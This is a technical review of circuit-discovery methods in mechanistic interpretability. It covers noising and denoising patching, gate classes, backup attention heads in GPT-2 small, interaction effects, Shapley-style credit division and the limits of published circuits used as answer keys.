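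A small circuit with six edges shows how the sorting works. B1 needs both A1 and A2, and B2 needs either A3 or A4. B1 adds 2 to the output and B2 adds 1, so the intact output is 3. In the corrupted run every component is inactive and the output is 0.

| Edge | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 → B1 | 2 | 0 | AND |
| A2 → B1 | 2 | 0 | AND |
| A3 → B2 | 0 | 1 | OR |
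| A4 → B2 | 0 | 1 | OR |
| B1 → output | 2 | 2 | Additive |
| B2 → output | 1 | 1 | Additive |

Any threshold below 1 sorts all six edges correctly. The next table shows how well different maps reproduce the output of 3 when everything else is corrupted.

| How the experimenter builds the map | Edges | Output of the map alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noising each edge separately, or EAP | 4 | 2 |
| Denoising each edge separately | 4 | 1 |
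| Greedy search with noising | 5 | 3 |
| Both directions | 6 | 3 |

The greedy map is the smallest faithful one, but it leaves out either A3 or A4. EAP's map keeps B2's edge to the output but drops both edges that activate B2, so it loses B2's whole contribution.

The removal test can't distinguish these maps. All four contain both edges into the output, and corrupting those two edges reduces the output to 0 whatever else the map includes. A map of just those two edges would also get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues derived a result about the number of edges needed when gates feed the output directly, but it doesn't carry over to circuits with several layers.

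### Mismatched thresholds

Sorting edges depends on both lists using comparable thresholds. Suppose the experimenter uses a threshold of 0.5 for the noising list and 1.5 for the denoising list in the six-edge circuit. B2's edge to the output appears only on the noising list, so the method classifies it as AND. The edges from A3 and A4 disappear from both lists. If the experimenter swaps the thresholds, the method classifies B2's edge as OR instead.

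Chen and colleagues check for this with a misalignment score. For the AND class, they remove one edge, then a second edge into the same component, and measure the effect of the second removal. In a real AND gate, the second removal should have almost no effect, because the first has already disabled the gate. If the effect is large, the class probably contains additive edges. The score compares this effect for the whole class with the effect after some edges have been taken out. A similar score for the OR class relies on the first removal having little effect and the second a large one.

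They tested the scores with a fixed noising list of 100 edges and denoising lists of 60 to 140 edges. Short denoising lists raised the AND score, and long ones raised the OR score. Across methods and tasks, the best match came when the noising list was 3% to 12% longer than the denoising list. They considered this difference small enough to use lists of equal length.

However, two lists of the same length always produce equal numbers of AND and OR edges. If each list has 100 edges and they share 60, then 40 edges are classed as AND and 40 as OR. These counts therefore can't be used to tell whether a network has more of one than the other. The score also needs two edges that enter the same component, so it would not detect the misclassified edge in the example, which is the only edge classed as AND that enters the output.

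### Experiments on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, comparing years, and matching pronouns to their subjects, such as completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They built maps of 100 to 5,000 edges with each of the three pruning methods.

They first checked whether the edges behaved as expected for their classes. The table shows a gate's effect on the output, measured as KL divergence, for the indirect-object task.

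| Class | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The sorting step considers edges individually, so it doesn't guarantee that two OR edges entering the same component can replace each other, but the OR result indicates that they could here.

The next table gives the completeness results for maps of 1,000 edges on the same task. Each cell shows the KL divergence after removing the map, with the network's remaining accuracy in brackets.

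| Method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.81 (40%) | 0.96 (34%) | 1.03 (33%) |
| EAP | 0.74 (39%) | 0.96 (29%) | 1.02 (26%) |
| Edge Pruning | 1.08 (32%) | 1.11 (27%) | 1.13 (26%) |

Removing the combined maps does more damage than removing the noising maps, especially with EAP, the method that misses OR gates entirely. But denoising alone accounts for most of the improvement. The reported variation in KL divergence is about 0.1, so the differences between denoising and the combined procedure are too small to be conclusive, and so are all the differences for Edge Pruning.

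Averaged over the three methods, combined maps were about as faithful as noising maps, and both were more faithful than denoising maps. With EAP, the combined maps were clearly more faithful than the noising maps. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of a significant overall difference in faithfulness makes it hard to show directly that their maps are better than existing ones.

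Combined maps also vary less from run to run. Chen and colleagues built 30 maps with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For Edge Pruning maps of 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, two noising maps disagreed on about 90 more edges than two combined maps. The difference was about 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This fits the explanation that noising-based methods choose arbitrarily at each OR gate.

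In a small experiment, they removed a language model's map for a set of harmful responses. Accuracy on that set fell from 93% to 13% with their map, compared with 29% for EAP's and 31% for Edge Pruning's. *CLUE* (2025) also applies the gate framework to making models forget selected material. It treats additive gates as OR gates in the part of the network to be forgotten and as AND gates in the part to be kept. This simplification is cautious because it disables every input that supports unwanted behaviour and preserves every input that supports wanted behaviour. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the gate framework to study how models change in later training.

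### Gate types and backup paths

The share of each gate type depends heavily on the pruning method. With Edge Pruning, additive edges made up 51% to 66% of the combined maps across all three tasks and the four reported map sizes. With ACDC, the three types were much closer in size, each making up 26% to 43% of the edges on the indirect-object task. EAP and Edge Pruning both found relatively few OR edges. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to how the methods select edges. ACDC keeps any edge above its threshold, while the other two favour edges with large individual effects, which additive edges tend to have. The shares therefore don't reliably measure how common each gate type is in the network.

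In the indirect-object circuit, the inputs of an OR gate nearly always had the same function, so Chen and colleagues describe OR gates as joining backup paths. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads feed one backup name mover. OR gates also connected components in nearby layers, whereas additive gates spanned the longest distances.

These "backup paths" are mostly redundant components rather than dormant backups. The three name movers do have dormant backups, but their edges to the output appear in the additive class.

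### Where the three classes fit poorly

Real effects vary continuously, so an edge's class depends partly on the threshold. An edge with the effects reported earlier for head L10H10 (0.11 under noising and 0.48 under denoising) would count as additive at a threshold of 0.1 and as OR at 0.2. Reporting both effects keeps information that the class label leaves out.

Some gates fit none of the three classes. Chen and colleagues mention XOR, which is active when exactly one input is active. Changing a single input alters the result whether both inputs start clean or both start corrupted, so the method would classify its edges as additive.

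Mixed gates cause a different problem. Suppose a component works if it receives A1 and A2 together, or A3 alone. Noising any one edge has no effect because the other route remains. Denoising one edge at a time finds A3 but misses A1 and A2, because each works only with the other. The method therefore reports a single OR edge. Since an OR gate needs at least two inputs, a lone OR edge is a sign that the map is missing an alternative route.

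Another way to look for missing alternatives is to remove each mapped edge from the map and, separately, from the full network. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for maps of four tasks. Every edge that mattered to the network also mattered to the map, but some mattered slightly to the map and not at all to the network. They suggest the maps may lack backups that the network has, and recommend checking any conclusion drawn from a map on the full network.

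Noising and denoising can both miss dormant backups, even when combined. Suppose a primary component P and its backup Q both send their output to the final layer, and Q stays inactive while it receives P's normal output. Pruning P's edge to the final layer leaves the edge from P to Q intact, so Q stays inactive and the behaviour breaks. Denoising P's edge to the final layer restores the behaviour. The method classifies this edge as additive, which may be why the name movers' edges were put in that class. It does not assign Q's edge to any class.

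The removal test can also miss Q. If the map contains P's edge to the final layer but not its edge to Q, removing the mapped edges still leaves Q inactive, so the map looks complete. Ablating all of P activates Q, and the behaviour survives. To check a map for dormant backups, an experimenter therefore needs to ablate whole components as well as the mapped edges.

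## Deciding what a circuit map does and does not show

Several circuit structures are often consistent with a component's direct effect and its effects under noising and denoising. The table lists these structures and an experiment that can help distinguish them.

| Noising | Denoising | Direct effect | Structures that fit | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Any | Link in a chain; additive contributor; component after an AND gate | Noise it together with a suspected neighbour and compare the damage with the sum of the single effects |
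| Large | Near zero | Any | Input to an AND gate | Denoise it together with the suspected other input |
| Near zero | Large | Any | Redundant component; primary component with a backup | Noise it while freezing the suspected partner |
| Near zero | Near zero | Large | Component whose output a later one cancels; component that the corruption leaves unchanged | Noise it while freezing everything after it |
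| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Irrelevant component; dormant backup; redundant component that feeds an AND gate | Remove the known primary components and measure again; noise suspected groups |

If noising and denoising both show a large effect for each component, noising the components together shows whether they contribute additively or form a chain. The damage adds up only if they contribute additively. A component after an AND gate behaves like any other link in a chain, so the gate can be detected only by testing its inputs.

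If a component has a large direct effect but neither noising nor denoising it changes the output, a later component may be erasing whatever the first one adds. In that case, freezing the later one makes the effect of noising visible. If the output still doesn't change, the first component probably has the same activation on both prompts, and the experimenter needs a different corruption.

Results in the last row are never enough to conclude firmly that a component is irrelevant. For example, L10H2 in the indirect-object circuit has small effects in both directions (0.05 and 0.13), and its role becomes clear only after the experimenter removes the name movers. Revealing another component's role might require removing a different set of components.

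Some components don't fit any row. Restoring the name mover L9H6 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.09, but noising it in the intact network also raises the difference, by 0.47. Whether L9H6 is important to the task therefore depends on how we define importance.

### Causes that ablation misses

Ablation resembles the but-for test in law, under which something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this idea of causation along with its known problems.

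Suppose that Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Philosophers call it overdetermination if the rocks arrive together and either would have broken the bottle. In that case, neither throw passes the test. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock arrives first and it alone breaks the bottle. Her throw still fails the test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Redundant components are a case of overdetermination, and a primary component with a dormant backup is a case of preemption. Mueller writes that in the second case, ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially, because if it compensates fully, ablating the primary component doesn't change the output and ablation misses both.

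Mueller expected preemption to be easier to investigate than simultaneous overdetermination, because researchers can ablate components they already know and see what takes over. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of most parallel causes probably add up, so removing any one cause makes a measurable difference. Later experiments have found cases that come close to simultaneous overdetermination, including pairs of OR edges in GPT-2 small where removing one edge hardly matters but removing both destroys the effect.

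Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a fast search, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The search would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds. The recommended remedy is to test in both directions and on varied prompts.

Partial contributions make it harder to decide what counts as a cause. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Under one legal test, only the necessary parts of a sufficient set of conditions are causes. Jane's dose is then not a cause, because Julie's was enough, and this would still be so if Jane had given 99% of a lethal dose. Dyrkolbotn therefore prefers to define a cause as something that contributes to the outcome, whether or not the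 outcome required it.

Under a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, whether Jane counts as a cause depends on what Julie could have done instead. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, both women count as causes, because Bob survives only if both give less. If Julie could also have given nothing, Jane no longer counts. Patching results also depend on what each component could have done instead, which the corrupted prompt determines.

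Dyrkolbotn also argues that a possible cause should count as preempted only if there is independent evidence of the preemption. By this standard, calling a circuit component a backup requires more than showing that its effect is small. There must also be evidence that another component holds it back, such as an increase in its effect when the experimenter removes the other component.

### Why connections do not always form a causal chain

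A map can show connections from A to B and from B to the output even when the output does not depend on A. Mueller shows why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

Suppose component B erases exactly what component A adds to a logit. B depends on A and the logit depends on B, but ablating A leaves the logit unchanged. Each connection on a circuit map therefore supports a claim only about the two components it joins. Dependence carries through from A to the output if A fully controls B and every path from A to the output passes through B. The whole residual stream can be such a bottleneck, but a single head or neuron rarely is.

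Keeping only components that affect the output can hide how intermediate results arise. An earlier map of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists included a layer-3 attention feature for "the next item" with no incoming connections. (A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers extract from a network and try to match to one concept.) Mueller repeated the search with the "next item" feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new map showed a path from detectors for particular numbers, through detectors for lists of numbers and increasing sequences, to that feature.

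### A component's own effect and its interactions

Vaidvanathan and colleagues analyse patching with causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In their terms, noising measures the natural indirect effect and denoising measures the pure indirect effect. Researchers usually take the noising result as the component's own contribution, but it has two parts:

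noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction, derived earlier for two inputs, is the part of the effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network. Such dependence is common in other sciences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, so no single number would describe the effect of alcohol on both groups.

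Interactions are possible almost everywhere in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around every component. Including them, the full difference between the clean and corrupted outputs is

clean output − corrupted output = component's own effect + effect of what bypasses it + interaction

For the three simple gates, with A as the component and B as everything else, this gives:

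| Gate | Clean − corrupted | A's own effect | B's own effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At an AND gate, the whole difference to be explained comes from the interaction between the two inputs, so neither input has a separate share. At an OR gate, the inputs' individual effects add up to twice the difference. Each input has a clear share only at an additive gate.

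The heads of the indirect-object circuit show how much this matters in practice. Values are rounded.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.85 | +0.02 | −0.83 |

Of the 144 heads, L8H6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising, while L9H6 ranks 142nd by noising but second by denoising. Only L11H10 has nearly the same effect in both directions, so its harm can be stated without specifying which run was patched.

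Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider several ways of removing the interactions, and each has a drawback.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rank heads by denoising | Leaves the interaction out of the score | Misses heads that work only together with others, including most of those that detect the repeated name |
| Use more similar prompts | Makes interactions smaller | Hides whatever both prompts share, including the work of the induction heads |
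| Patch whole groups | Includes the interactions within each group | Leaves interactions between groups |
| Test every combination | Accounts for all interactions | Requires far too many runs |

Patching a group of components also adds interactions that single patches cannot measure. A group of ten has 1,013 of these interactions. The interaction between the indirect-object circuit and the heads outside it is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude than the 1.44 drop in logit difference from noising the outside heads alone.

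A faithfulness test noises everything outside the circuit, so it is also a group patch, and its score includes all these interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. A large interaction is a warning that the result may change with the prompts or the state of other components.

### Interpreting joint removals

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the effect of removing two parts together. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated selected attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models, separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.81 (about 24%) smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper interprets this as redundancy, because the two effects overlap.

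The gate analysis suggests a different interpretation, because ablating redundant parts together typically has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, while ablating serial parts together typically has a smaller one. The AlphaMed result could arise because the heads feed the ablated neurons, or because the measure cannot fall much further once the model performs poorly.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes non-additive effects of removing groups of heads as the signature of redundancy. But removing serial components also has non-additive effects, so a difference between the group's effect and the sum of the individual effects means little without its sign.

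Even a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects doesn't always indicate a backup. Noising the S-inhibition head L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and noising the negative name mover L10H7 raises it by 1.25. If these effects added, they would roughly cancel, but noising both heads lowers the logit difference by about 0.60. Neither head is a backup for the other. L10H7 does about half as much harm when L8H6 is noised, so noising L10H7 as well brings less benefit. A joint effect larger than the sum therefore indicates a backup only when both components help the task.

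### Dividing credit between components

Shapley values, a method from game theory, let the experimenter measure a component's effect without having to choose between the intact and the corrupted network. The experimenter ablates all the selected components, then restores them one at a time and records how much each adds. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of restoration. With two components, this is the average of the noising and denoising effects.

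Shapley values give each input of an OR gate half of the credit, which seems fair because either input would have been enough. But they also give each input of an AND gate half, so we can't tell from the value whether the output would survive losing one input. A primary component and its perfect backup also get half each, although the backup does nothing in the intact network, because Shapley values measure what a component could contribute across many damaged networks rather than what it contributes in normal operation.

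Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the single value with three. They measure how much a component adds when different sets of the others are present, and then calculate:

- unique part = smallest gain in any setting
- redundant part = gain when all the others are ablated − smallest gain
- synergistic part = largest gain in any setting − gain when all the others are ablated

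| Gate | Shapley value of each input | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Scores for pairs of components have a similar weakness to Shapley values, because a pair can be redundant in one setting and synergistic in another. Aghilar and colleagues prove a more extreme result for three switches whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are on. Knowing the states of any two switches doesn't help predict the output without the third. Some standard pair scores are therefore zero, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ±1/4. The three-part method correctly classifies each switch as purely synergistic. The proof covers only this example.

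They then applied the method to ten heads of the indirect-object circuit. Ten heads form only 1,024 combinations, so they tested them all in about 21 minutes on one processor.

| Head | Gain with the other nine ablated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (name mover) | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| L10H0 (name mover) | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| L8H6 (S-inhibition) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
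| L5H5 (induction) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

The name movers are of little use when all the other selected heads are ablated, which makes sense because nothing then directs them to the right name. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching would hardly detect L9H9 and L10H0. But their single-head score measures a head with the other nine ablated, while ordinary ablation removes one head and leaves the rest of the network intact, so a low score on their test is weak evidence of what ordinary ablation would show.

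They also report that heads with the same role are mostly redundant, but their averages for the ten heads contradict this. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy, and pairs of S-inhibition heads averaged 0.20 and 0.04. When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy in both groups.

The results depend heavily on which heads the experimenter includes. The synergistic part of L9H9 was 0.59 in the set of ten and 2.56 in the set of 26. One reason may be that the method uses the largest and smallest gains, and extreme values are more likely when there are more combinations. An extreme may also come from a combination of ablations that puts the network in a highly unnatural state. The ranges are still informative. In the set of 26, the gain from L10H7 ran from −2.02 to +1.78, so calling that head simply harmful would be misleading.

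*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) also ranks heads by synergy and redundancy. Disturbing the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced performance much more than disturbing random heads or the most redundant ones. The paper argues that damage to redundant parts should have little effect because redundancy makes a network robust. That is true when one copy is removed, but removing every copy should break the behaviour. If disturbing a whole group of redundant heads does little harm, either other copies remain outside the group or the heads contributed little.

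### Several maps can fit the same behaviour

A faithful circuit map may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could support several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm did not solve the problem, because more than one algorithm could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activations.

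Redundancy alone can produce many maps. A minimal map includes only one input from each OR gate, so a network with ten separate two-input OR gates has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small and faithful maps. Finding one of them doesn't show that it is the only circuit for the behaviour, which would require showing that the alternatives don't work. Including all the inputs of each OR gate removes this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity about what the circuit computes.

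Circuits are also only one way to describe how a network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research from the 1990s that grouped the internal states of recurrent networks and described their decisions as moves between states.

Faithfulness scores change with the method of ablation, as Miller and colleagues warned in 2024, so they do not establish on their own what a circuit map shows. For the published indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the full network when they replaced the other heads with averages. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a gap of 1.44 when they instead used activations from individual prompts with unrelated names. The two teams used different samples of prompts but the same circuit heads.

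Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, trace a model's response to a single prompt through the features that are active on it. The graph therefore omits any backup feature that is inactive on that prompt, and the researchers list inactive features among the method's limitations. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot show a name mover changing where a backup head attends. To look for backups, an experimenter would have to intervene on the original model and examine what changes.

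### Using a map to guide training

Some methods map a model's circuit for a task, then train the parts on the map and freeze the rest. *Navigating by Old Maps* tested this approach on two open language models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained each model on a target task while trying to preserve its ability to answer general science questions.

Training the whole model changed the circuits, even for tasks the model already did well. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP layers. The researchers measured change by adding up the differences across all connections, so noise in the individual measurements probably accounts for some of it.

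Comparing mapped components with random ones gives more direct evidence about whether the maps are useful. In Mistral-7B, the researchers trained either 800 mapped components (each a single weight matrix) or 800 random ones, with the same balance between attention and MLP layers. Both methods gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but the mapped components had no substantial advantage over the random ones, so the benefit seems to come from training fewer parameters. With larger maps, the mapped components did better than random ones.

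The researchers suggest that a map drawn before training freezes parts the task will need later. To test this, they trained the whole model once, mapped the result and used that map to guide a new training run from the start. On arithmetic, this later map clearly improved accuracy. The method isn't practical, because it requires a full training run first, but the result supports their explanation.

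The initial map may be more useful when the task depends mainly on factual knowledge in MLP layers. The researchers tried to make a model forget either hazardous biological knowledge or how to continue repeated patterns.

| Material to forget | Components trained | Forgetting score | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biological knowledge | Mapped | 0.736 | 0.457 |
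| Pattern continuation | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Pattern continuation | Mapped | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The map's advantage is only about one or two percentage points larger for biological knowledge. Even a map that accurately describes the network's current behaviour therefore gives limited guidance about which parts to train.

### Published circuits as answer keys

Researchers often judge a new method by whether it reproduces a published circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published analyses to test an AI system that runs experiments on individual components and describes what they do. The system's descriptions, produced using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1, often agreed with those of human researchers, but agreement was a poor measure of quality.

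Some of the published labels were questionable. One study had called a head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. So the AI system may not have been wrong when it failed to confirm the label.

Claude could also produce one of the answers without seeing any experimental results. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads and their roles. Its list of duplicate-token heads contained all three published ones and two others. To find out whether the system relied on memory, they mixed increasing amounts of noise into its experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply when noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone did not explain its performance. At lower levels of noise, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that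 the system was recalling the circuit or that the real results were still clear enough to use.

For redundancy, the biggest problem with an answer key is that it can omit relevant heads. The key that Haklay and colleagues used for GPT-2 small has 18 heads in six groups. That matches the size of the published circuit without its eight backups, so the key seems unable to test whether a system can recognise a backup. Even the full list of 26 omits L11H1 and L11H6, the two further candidates that Gong and colleagues identified, so a method that finds either one would score lower. Researchers also do not always use the same 26 heads. The list in Aghilar and colleagues' larger analysis includes three heads that are not in the published circuit and omits three of its backups.

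Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test a grouping of heads without already knowing the correct one. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers used the size of the change as a distance between heads and scored how well different groupings kept similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For GPT-2 small's indirect-object heads, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28. This supports the published grouping, though 0.21 is a modest score. The test can suggest which heads might be redundant, but two heads with the same function may both be necessary, so the experimenter also has to remove them separately and together.

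### What to report with a map

A circuit map needs enough detail for a reader to know which claims the experiments support. The reference condition, which is the state of the rest of the network during each test, is especially easy to leave out. The rest of the network may be intact, corrupted or missing certain components. The table gives an example description for Wang and colleagues' map of the indirect-object task.

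| Item | Description |
|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 small with its original weights; the map covers attention heads, and all MLP layers keep running |
| Prompts | Sentences from 15 templates; replacement values come from prompts with three unrelated names |
| Intervention | Path patching to find the heads; mean ablation to test the circuit |
| Measure | Average logit difference between the two names |
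| Reference condition | Intact network for the main heads; network without the three name movers for the backups |
| Knockouts tested | The three name movers together, whole classes of heads, random sets, and sets chosen to expose differences |
| Known gaps | Some mixed sets of heads affect the circuit and the full network very differently |

It would also help to report each component's noising, denoising and direct effects, how much these effects vary across prompts, and whether other searches produced different maps. A statement such as "L10H6 is a backup name mover" then means specifically that, on these prompts, L10H6 contributes more to the right name after the experimenter ablates the three name movers. Separate tests are needed to find out whether it does the same on other text, after other ablations, or in a fine-tuned version of the network.
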